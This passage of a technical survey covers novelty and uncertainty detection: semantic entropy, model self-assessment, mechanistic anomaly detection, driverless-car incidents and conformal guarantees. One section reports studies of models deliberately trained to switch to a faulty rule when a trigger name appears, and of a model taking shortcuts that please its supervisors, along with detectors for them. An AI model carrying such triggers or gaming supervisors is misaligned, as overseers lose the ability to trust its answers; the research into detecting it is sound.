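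The models also barely used the signal when a name was unfamiliar. Of their 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 concerned obscure or invented ones, yet only two of the 2,520 were refusals and one was hedged. Similarly, Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

A detector that reads a model's activations can use information that the model's answers don't express, but the signal it reads must track what it is meant to detect. Among famous athletes, Brzezinka's concentration scores separated correct from incorrect answers no better than a simple measure based on the answer's first token. A classifier trained on the activations scored 0.93 for the largest model, but results were inconsistent across models and grading thresholds, and Brzezinka calls the 0.93 result suggestive.

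Other work on activation-based detectors also suggests that familiarity is easier to detect than correctness. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that was active before incorrect answers. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732, well below what familiarity detectors achieve on names. Brzezinka also cites a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which classifiers trained to detect true answers failed to generalize across datasets. In Brzezinka's tests, a classifier for familiar names kept an average AUROC of at least 0.92 when applied to other types of name.

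One reason for the difference may be that a model can learn to recognise a name from many kinds of text, while a particular fact about the person or thing named may appear in very few. Facts that appear only once in training are a likely source of false statements.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

Farquhar and colleagues test the answer instead of the name, by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much their meanings vary. This resembles measuring disagreement between models, but here the answers differ only because one model generates tokens partly at random.

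The method, called semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. **Sample.** Generate ten answers to the question and record their probabilities.
2. **Group by meaning.** Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A second language model judges this, taking the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together.
3. **Compute the entropy.** Add up the probabilities within each group *c*, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate

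SE = −Σ_c *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*)

If the probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace *P*(*c*).

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers when asked for the capital of France, and all of them mean Paris. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of log 10, or 2.30. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it is zero. Now suppose the model is asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and it answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, six times and KRAS G12D four times. The semantic entropy is 0.67, even if the wording is otherwise identical.

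Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic. The AUROC here is the chance that a wrong answer has a higher score than a right one.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
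| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

The classifier did worse on questions from a different collection than its training questions. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, which helps when the questions are unfamiliar.

The method can put correct answers in different groups because one is more detailed than another. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method grouped these separately and wrongly treated the answer as unreliable. A question with many good answers, such as a request to name a fruit, would also produce high entropy without any lack of knowledge. A high score therefore doesn't by itself identify epistemic uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues don't try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

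More seriously, the method misses a wrong answer that a model gives every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and say it doesn't help with errors that a model learned from its training data or makes through faulty reasoning. If Claude 3.5 Haiku named the same wrong paper for Karpathy in all ten answers, the semantic entropy would be zero.

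Rephrasing the question may expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under another phrasing from errors that recur under every phrasing. It treats knowledge as accessible if any tested phrasing produces a correct answer. It calls the recurring errors "confabulation", almost the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' usage. Consistency checks cannot detect errors that recur under every phrasing.

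Brzezinka's comparison suggests that semantic entropy and familiarity scores complement each other. Semantic entropy, computed from five answers per question, separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, lower than the familiarity score's. But it separated correct from incorrect answers about famous athletes with an AUROC of up to 0.87, a task on which the familiarity score failed. A designer could use familiarity to screen the question and semantic entropy to check the answer, although the second step multiplies the computation needed to answer.

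### Unfamiliar tasks

Generating ten complete attempts at a long task, such as fixing a program, may take too much computation. Asking the model before it starts how likely it is to succeed takes less. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could largely predict whether they knew the answer to a question, but recent tests on harder tasks are less encouraging.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except among Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their estimated chances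 of success, so their poor decisions came from the estimates.

Overconfidence persists in models from 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing tasks in a command-line terminal from the task description alone. On one benchmark, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

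Overconfident estimates can still be useful if they rank the tasks correctly, as with a classifier's confidence. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models were comparatively unreliable when asked to rate their skill from a description of a prediction task. On many tasks, however, they were more accurate on the individual cases where they gave more extreme probabilities, which could help a designer decide when to ignore their predictions.

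Training can improve these judgements. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They sampled five answers to each problem. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then used reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 when the model chose to solve a solvable problem or pass on an unsolvable one, and −1 otherwise.

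Training a model to judge its abilities can also change those abilities. When Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained models to output the label directly, the models kept on average only about a third of their original performance in mathematics, whereas with reinforcement learning they kept all of it. The researchers therefore sampled new answers after training and judged each model's choices against what it could do at that point.

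The table compares methods for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on mathematics. Macro F1 is a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over the two choices, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | When it decides | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | Before answering | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | After five answers | 0.75 |
| Lowest token probability | After one answer | 0.76 |
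| Agreement among answers | After five answers | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | Before answering | 0.80 |

The untrained model's score is poor. A model that could solve 82% of the problems would score about 0.45 by attempting all of them. One version of this model, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, could solve close to that share. It chose to attempt almost exactly the right number of problems, but often chose the wrong ones. Only 79% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had attempted everything.

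Reinforcement learning gave correct choices 88% of the time, and it also helped on some datasets outside the training set. Scores on science questions were lower, between 0.57 and 0.69 across six models. The method learns from problems with known answers, so it is not guaranteed to work on a task unlike any of them.

### Familiar inputs and unfamiliar processing

In the last case, the input looks normal and the answer may too, but the network reaches the answer in an unusual way. For example, a model that usually works out its answers might sometimes use a shortcut that happens to please its supervisors. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, flags such cases by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on trusted examples. It doesn't require anyone to understand what the activity means.

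Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested mechanistic anomaly detection on models that they had deliberately trained to answer in two ways. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on several kinds of question, including arithmetic, city populations and whether a text is positive or negative. The models learned to give the true answer when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob.

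The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the "Alice" names, and the researchers tested them on hard questions with 12 other names from each group. Both kinds of test prompt were harder than the trusted examples and contained new names, so a detector that reacted only to difficulty or to new names couldn't separate them. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted activations in each layer. Others estimated how much the answer would change if the activity in parts of the network were replaced by its average.

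The results varied greatly between tasks and models. The table gives the AUROC for separating "Bob" prompts from "Alice" prompts, averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Positive or negative text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The best detectors scored 1.000 on addition and multiplication for both models. The failure on positive and negative text is more worrying because the models had clearly learned both behaviours there. The population results are harder to interpret because the correct answer happened to be "true" for every easy "Alice" question and for none of the hard ones, so even the normal test examples differed from the trusted ones.

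Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that could use unlabelled test prompts. The best of these had an average AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best detectors that used only trusted examples. Detectors that use test prompts suit a designer who can collect suspicious cases over time, but they don't suit one who must catch the first such case.

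Detection worked about as well when the true answer and the rule of thumb agreed as when they disagreed. With unlabelled prompts, for example, the best detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.926 when they agreed and 0.964 when they disagreed. So the detectors respond to something other than wrong answers, as they are meant to. However, they may be responding to the model's internal marker for "Bob" names and not to the faulty reasoning. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test with only one name of each kind, and Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were picking up the name.

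Using several detectors may not help much, since most of them flag the same inputs. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's performance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of a detector based on neighbouring examples. Its correlation with the performance of a detector that measured the effects of replacing parts of the network was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve detection.

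Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and more realistic tests. They found worse detection in Llama, the more capable of their two models, whereas Bai and colleagues had earlier found that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models. Results from two models released in 2023 and 2024 can't establish which pattern holds for current ones.

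## Unfamiliar situations in vehicles and robots

A situation can be new to a machine even when every object in it is familiar. In November 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Patrol cars and slow traffic are both common on freeways, so a detector that scored each vehicle separately would probably not have flagged any of them, even though their arrangement meant that nobody should pass.

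Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, give a kangaroo, a vehicle with a trailer and a change of light or weather as examples of novelty on the road. All three concern single objects or how they look. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, say detection must also cover interactions between road users and how the surroundings change.

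Interactions take time to observe. In a single frame, a person waiting at the kerb may look the same as a person about to step out. But a car travelling at 44 mph covers about 20 metres every second, so it moves further down the road with each extra frame of evidence. A detector for a moving machine must therefore raise its alarm while there is still time to respond, because a later alarm is as useless as a miss. The time between the alarm and the harm it is meant to prevent is called the lead time.

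### The conditions a system is built for

The operational design domain (ODD, easily confused with OOD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, and they make safety claims only for those conditions. The ODD differs from the range of situations that the training data cover, and Hodge and colleagues use four regions to show how. *W* is everything the system could meet in the real world, *C* is the ODD, and *M* is the part of the ODD that the trained model represents. *B* marks gaps inside *M*, where the model makes errors because of its structure or training.

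Their example is a detector of traffic signs in a car developed for Europe.

| Sign | Region | Inside the ODD? | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign | Outside *C* | No | Designers never intended the car to meet it |
| A rare European sign | In *C*, outside *M* | Yes | Too few training images |
| A European sign the model failed to learn | *B* | Yes | Training settings that gave the best overall score |

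A car can check some limits of its operational design domain (ODD) directly, for example by comparing its position with a map. This would keep a car designed for Europe out of China, but it wouldn't reveal that the car had failed to learn a European sign. A novelty detector might flag the sign but miss a street just outside the mapped area that looks like any other. Designers therefore need both kinds of check. Hodge and colleagues note that the ODD of a car meant to drive anywhere is the whole real world, so any gap in what the car has learned lies inside its ODD.

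### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which Uber allowed it to drive itself, covered mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, day and night, and most weather. The crash happened within these limits, on a dry, lit road along a route that Uber's test cars had already driven about 50,000 times.

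The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
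| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It kept reclassifying the woman, so it never had a long enough record to predict that she was crossing. Uber had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among pedestrians' goals. The software could still have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

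The class "other" meant an unknown object, much like the "none of these" class that some designers add to image classifiers. The software put the woman in this class several times. When it did, it treated her as stationary and ignored her unless she was directly in the car's path. Her changing classification could also have served as a warning, since it resembles disagreement between models, but its usefulness would depend on how often ordinary objects change class.

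The alarm came 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second. At 44 mph, a car with those limits needs about 41 metres to stop, or 2.1 seconds of warning. The software delayed braking only in emergencies, when avoiding a collision required harder braking than this and the car had the least time to spare. It then waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

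After that second, the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits. The software then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber relied on the operator as the fallback, but she had spent most of the last six seconds looking down at the centre console. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

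Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with the emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and to brake at once even if braking can only reduce the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the changes fix this problem, but Uber already knew about the crash when it made them, so the result is weak evidence about other problems. Uber also reported no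 rise in false alarms after removing the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### From a score to a response

A runtime monitor is a component that checks, while a machine is operating, whether the machine's software can still be relied on. A typical one works in four steps:

1. Compute a novelty score from the latest sensor readings.
2. Combine the scores from successive frames.
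3. Compare the result with a threshold.
4. If it exceeds the threshold, choose a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or asking a human.

The score can be any of those used for single images, or one for a whole scene, such as forward-prediction error, which rises when traffic moves unexpectedly. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) score each object separately in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*. An object detector draws a box around everything it finds and assigns each box to a known class. Their method, PLUM, uses the network's features inside the box to compute a Mahalanobis distance, then ranks that distance among those of familiar boxes of similar size, treating boxes that touch the edge of the image separately.

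Ranking each box only against others of its size matters because small boxes can have larger distances whatever they contain. In an example by Lee, Park and Kang, familiar objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and the averages for novel objects are 2 higher. A single threshold for all boxes catches no novel objects in large ones, and the AUROC is 0.71. Comparing boxes only within the same size raises the AUROC to 0.92. In a test on real images, the detector labelled a giraffe "horse" with 96% confidence, but PLUM ranked it among the most unusual 0.2% of comparable boxes.

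With driving scenes as the familiar data, PLUM had an AUROC of 0.951 on one set of novel objects and 0.975 on another. The novel objects came from general photograph collections, so differences in image style may have made them easier to detect. PLUM can't score an object that the detector doesn't draw a box around, and it can't detect unusual arrangements of familiar objects.

Even a good score produces many false alarms on the road. Suppose a monitor flags the most unusual 5% of familiar boxes, and a car has 20 objects in view and processes ten frames a second. It would then raise ten false alarms every second. Combining frames can remove most of them. One common method keeps a running total:

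*c*ₜ = max(0, *c*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *k*)

Here *s*ₜ is the novelty score in frame *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the scores of familiar objects rarely exceed for long. Suppose *k* is 1 and the monitor raises an alarm when *c* exceeds 3. A single frame with a score of 3 raises *c* to 2, and *c* returns to zero if the next two scores are zero. A steady score of 2 adds 1 in every frame and triggers the alarm in the fourth. At ten frames a second, the alarm comes 0.3 seconds after the first high score, and a car at 44 mph travels 6 metres in that time.

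The running total works only if the software recognises the same object from frame to frame. Uber's software instead discarded the woman's history whenever it reclassified her. The method also does not help with unusual but harmless objects, such as an odd trailer, because their scores can stay high in every frame.

The last step is to choose a response. Arizona's rules for driverless cars, which the NTSB quotes, require a car to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails, and give a complete stop as an example. But a car stopped in a freeway lane or an intersection is itself a hazard. Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping and gives the system more time. At a given deceleration, halving the speed also cuts the braking distance to a quarter. A human can resolve situations that the software can't, if the situation can wait and somebody is free to answer.

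The threshold for triggering a response can be lower when the response does little harm, by the same reasoning as Chow's rule for rejecting a printed character. If a needless slowdown has a loss of 1 and a crash a loss of 1,000, slowing down is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing a crash. A full stop in traffic has a higher loss, so it needs stronger evidence.

### A robot hand that recovers

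A robot may do better to return to a situation it knows than to stop. Kumar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation*, built a monitor for a robot hand that turns a screwdriver. They disturbed the hand with outside forces that could, for example, make a finger slip out of position.

One monitor for a robot hand that turns a screwdriver scores the movements the robot could make next. A diffusion model trained on normal runs of the task generates several possible movements from the current positions of the hand and the screwdriver. The monitor then adds noise to each movement and estimates the movement's likelihood from how well the model can remove the noise. If the average likelihood is below a threshold, the robot stops turning the screwdriver and begins to recover.

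The same model finds a target by generating a movement from the current position, but partway through the generation process it can also change that starting position. The result is a familiar position that is still influenced by the current one. Without that influence, the target might be a position that the hand could hardly reach. The robot then plans which fingers will keep hold of the screwdriver and which will let go and regrip it. After moving, it computes the score again and repeats the recovery if the position is still unfamiliar. Planning each recovery this way takes a lot of computation, so Kumar and colleagues trained a second diffusion model to propose the plan directly.

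On a real robot hand, recovery improved performance on the screwdriver task by 96%. Of the methods tested, only this method could attempt a recovery without causing a catastrophic failure, such as dropping the tool. The 96% measures detection and recovery together, so it doesn't show what share of unfamiliar positions the monitor caught, how many false alarms it raised or how much lead time it gave.

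The task also avoids much of the difficulty of driving, because the robot has advantages that a car rarely has. Kumar and colleagues assume that everything is at rest before each action, so the robot has time to decide. They also assume that the shapes of the hand and the object are known and that a simulator is available, which they consider realistic for a factory.

### When many cars ask for help at once

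On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they recognised the situation and had a rule for it. But they sometimes requested human confirmation that a choice was safe, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

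A remote worker answers such a request by advising the car on the safest action, and the car normally then proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The worker doesn't drive the car. Waymo told a public hearing that about 70 of these workers are on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet has more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

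A small team can be enough if cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute. The team then gets ten requests a minute on average, and almost never more than 25. A power cut raises the chance for every car at once, so the average from ordinary days no longer applies. If 70 workers can each answer one request a minute and 100 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 13 minutes to reach a worker. Testing one car at a time wouldn't reveal this problem, however accurate the car's monitor was.

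The waiting cars also made the original situation worse by adding to the congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This is probably a count of stops, because Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, gives Waymo's Bay Area fleet as just over 800 cars, and GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more.

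Waymo attributes the cars' waits to the backlog, while CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies, since hiring more remote workers doesn't help a car that can't reach them. Stanford CIS also reports that some robotaxis were blocking others. Advising one car at a time may not clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

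Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark signals "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and expand its training for emergency crews. The software change should reduce requests in the next power cut, but only by making that one situation more familiar. An earthquake could put the whole fleet in a different unfamiliar situation, and Philip Koopman, an engineering professor quoted by Cyprus Mail, wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told the same outlet that companies should have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

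### When cars do not stop

CBS News reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026, after several had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in April and May and kept driving when they should have stopped. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or they might put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. A better novelty detector could help with the first problem, but the second can occur even if detection works perfectly, because it arises when the software chooses how to respond.

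A software update allowed the cars to return to freeways in July. In November, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Waymo said the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Restricting freeway driving narrows the cars' operational design domain (ODD), a fallback that doesn't depend on the cars recognising a construction zone.

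## What can be guaranteed, and what benchmarks show

A designer who has only familiar examples can guarantee a limit on a detector's false alarms but not on its misses. Familiar inputs held back from training show how often a threshold wrongly flags familiar inputs as novel. They contain no information about novel inputs, so any limit on misses depends on an assumption about what novel inputs are like.

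### A guarantee on false alarms

The limit on false alarms comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any model's scores into decisions with a known error rate. The designer first computes novelty scores for *n* familiar inputs that the detector did not train on, called the calibration set. A new input *x* then gets a conformal p-value:

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of *x*) / (*n* + 1)

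The detector flags *x* if its p-value is at most a chosen level α. For example, with *n* = 999 and α = 0.05, if 19 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02, and the detector flags the input. If 120 are, the p-value is 0.121 and the input passes.

If *x* is familiar, it and the calibration inputs are 1,000 draws from the same source, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from first to 1,000th. The detector flags *x* only if it ranks in the top 50, so a familiar input has a 5% chance of being flagged. The 1 in the numerator counts *x* itself. Without the 1, an input that scored higher than the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, although one familiar input in 1,000 scores that high.

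*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that the guarantee holds for any distribution of familiar inputs. It also holds for almost any score, which makes it easy to obtain but limits its value. A detector that scored inputs at random would satisfy it but would flag only 5% of novel inputs.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration inputs and a new familiar input are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. Switching to a new camera after calibration breaks it, and this covariate shift can push the false-alarm rate far above 5% even if every object photographed belongs to a known class.

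The 5% is also an average over all familiar inputs. If 80% of a car's images are taken by day and 20% at night, false-alarm rates of 1% by day and 21% at night would satisfy the guarantee. Recent work such as *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) is intended to reduce this unevenness with localized p-values, which give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input.

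The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over calibration sets, and a designer usually has only one. With 999 calibration inputs and α at 0.05, about 95% of calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested this with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images, and the rates varied almost exactly as predicted. They note that published AUROC and FPR@95 figures vary similarly because they come from finite test sets, and propose corrected versions that overstate performance only with a small, chosen probability. Bates and colleagues offer a similar correction for p-values, but it makes detectors miss more novel inputs.

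### Many inputs at once

When novel inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 novel inputs among 1,000,000, that rate produced 49,950 false alarms. A designer can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of *m* inputs and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *k*α/*m*, where α is the chosen limit. It then flags the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values.

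Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the proof was needed because all the p-values share one calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every test input gets a p-value that is too small. Some other methods fail for this reason, including Fisher's test, which combines the p-values of a whole batch to decide whether it contains any novel input. With large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, it raises a false alarm for 20.5% of entirely familiar batches instead of the intended 5%.

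*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) allows each novel input to come from a different, arbitrary distribution, and the guarantee still holds. But the procedure can satisfy the guarantee by flagging nothing. With *m* at 1,000,000 and α at 0.1, flagging 1,000 inputs requires p-values of 0.0001 or less, which are impossible with fewer than 9,999 calibration examples. With 999 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 10,000 inputs have that p-value.

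The same ranking argument can limit misses if the designer has examples of what the detector must catch. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses it to control the miss rate of a camera-based alarm. With 999 held-back images of fires, for example, a designer can set the threshold so that the alarm has at most a 5% chance of missing a new fire. This limit applies only to fires from the same source as those images. The designer of a novelty detector has no such set of examples of the inputs it must catch.

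### Why more familiar data may not reduce misses

A detector misses every novel input if all of them fall in the region it accepts. Learning theorists have studied whether more examples of familiar inputs can prevent this, and under what assumptions.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set out the problem as follows. A learner receives *n* labelled examples from a familiar distribution with *K* classes. In use, a share π of the inputs comes from a novel distribution, and the correct label for all of these is *K* + 1. The learner knows neither π nor the novel distribution. It tries to minimise the risk:

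risk = (1 − π) × average loss on familiar inputs + π × average loss on novel inputs

Detection is learnable if some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk that any classifier in a chosen set can reach as the number of training examples, *n*, grows. The same rate of approach must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that this requires a single classifier to come as close as desired to the best possible result on familiar inputs and on novel inputs at once, which is impossible when the two overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and novel ones from 1 to 3. A classifier can avoid all errors on familiar inputs by accepting everything, or all errors on novel inputs by flagging everything, but it can't do both, because an input at 1.5 could be either. Accepting that input is better if π, the share of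 inputs that are novel, is below one half, and flagging it is better if π is above one half. The training data look the same for every π, so no amount of data can show which response is better.

Detection is therefore not learnable when the two distributions can be anything. Fang and colleagues prove the same for AUROC, which doesn't depend on π. The ranking that maximises AUROC still depends on the novel distribution, which the learner never sees.

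Ruling out overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable either. In ordinary classification, a set of classifiers is learnable if it has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Neural networks usually meet this condition. Yet Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images of CIFAR's size is finite, but it is about 10^7398, so a guarantee that depends on it is of no practical use.

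Detection is learnable in some restricted cases. In one, there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, and each has a single classifier that is close to the best against every novel distribution that could accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers should build different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

### Many boundaries fit the same examples

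Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic and distinguish two kinds of success. Detection is uniformly learnable if a designer can say in advance how many examples are enough for every pair of distributions under consideration. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the distribution and has no upper limit.

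Even the weaker kind of success is impossible if the only assumption is that the familiar and novel regions don't overlap. Infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples, from a single boundary around all of them to a tiny circle around each. Each of these boundaries is correct for some pair of distributions that could have produced the examples.

For example, suppose one familiar source produces any number between 0 and 1, and its novel inputs all lie between 2 and 3. A second familiar source picks from a list of a trillion numbers scattered evenly between 0 and 1, and its novel inputs come from another such list that shares no numbers with the first. After 1,000 examples the two sources look the same, because neither is likely to have repeated a number. Yet the detector should accept every unseen number between 0 and 1 if the data came from the first source, and flag those on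 the other list if it came from the second. However many examples the algorithm collects from the first source before it stops, a long enough list could have produced examples that look the same.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can keep its expected risk below π(1 − π) for every such pair. When π is 0.1, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input has a risk of 10%. Their proof also disproves a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the chosen set contains a perfect detector.

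In ordinary learning theory, the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that succeeds on every problem. A version of it also applies to novelty detection. Suppose that there are sets of points of every size that could be divided between familiar and novel in every possible way, and that the sources can produce their points with any frequencies. Then no number of examples fixed in advance is enough to guarantee success. After a detector has seen 1,000 familiar points, for example, any point it hasn't seen could still be either familiar or novel.

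### Accepting only what could not be novel

Garov and Chaudhuri also describe a procedure for using whatever assumptions a designer is willing to make:

1. List every pair of familiar and novel distributions that satisfies the assumptions and could have produced the training examples.
2. Mark every input that the novel distribution in any of these pairs could produce.
3. Accept only the inputs left unmarked.

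If its assumptions are true, this detector never misses a novel input, but it may raise many false alarms. The conformal test instead limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. If the only assumption is that the regions don't overlap, almost any input outside the training set could be novel, so the detector accepts little more than exact copies of its training examples.

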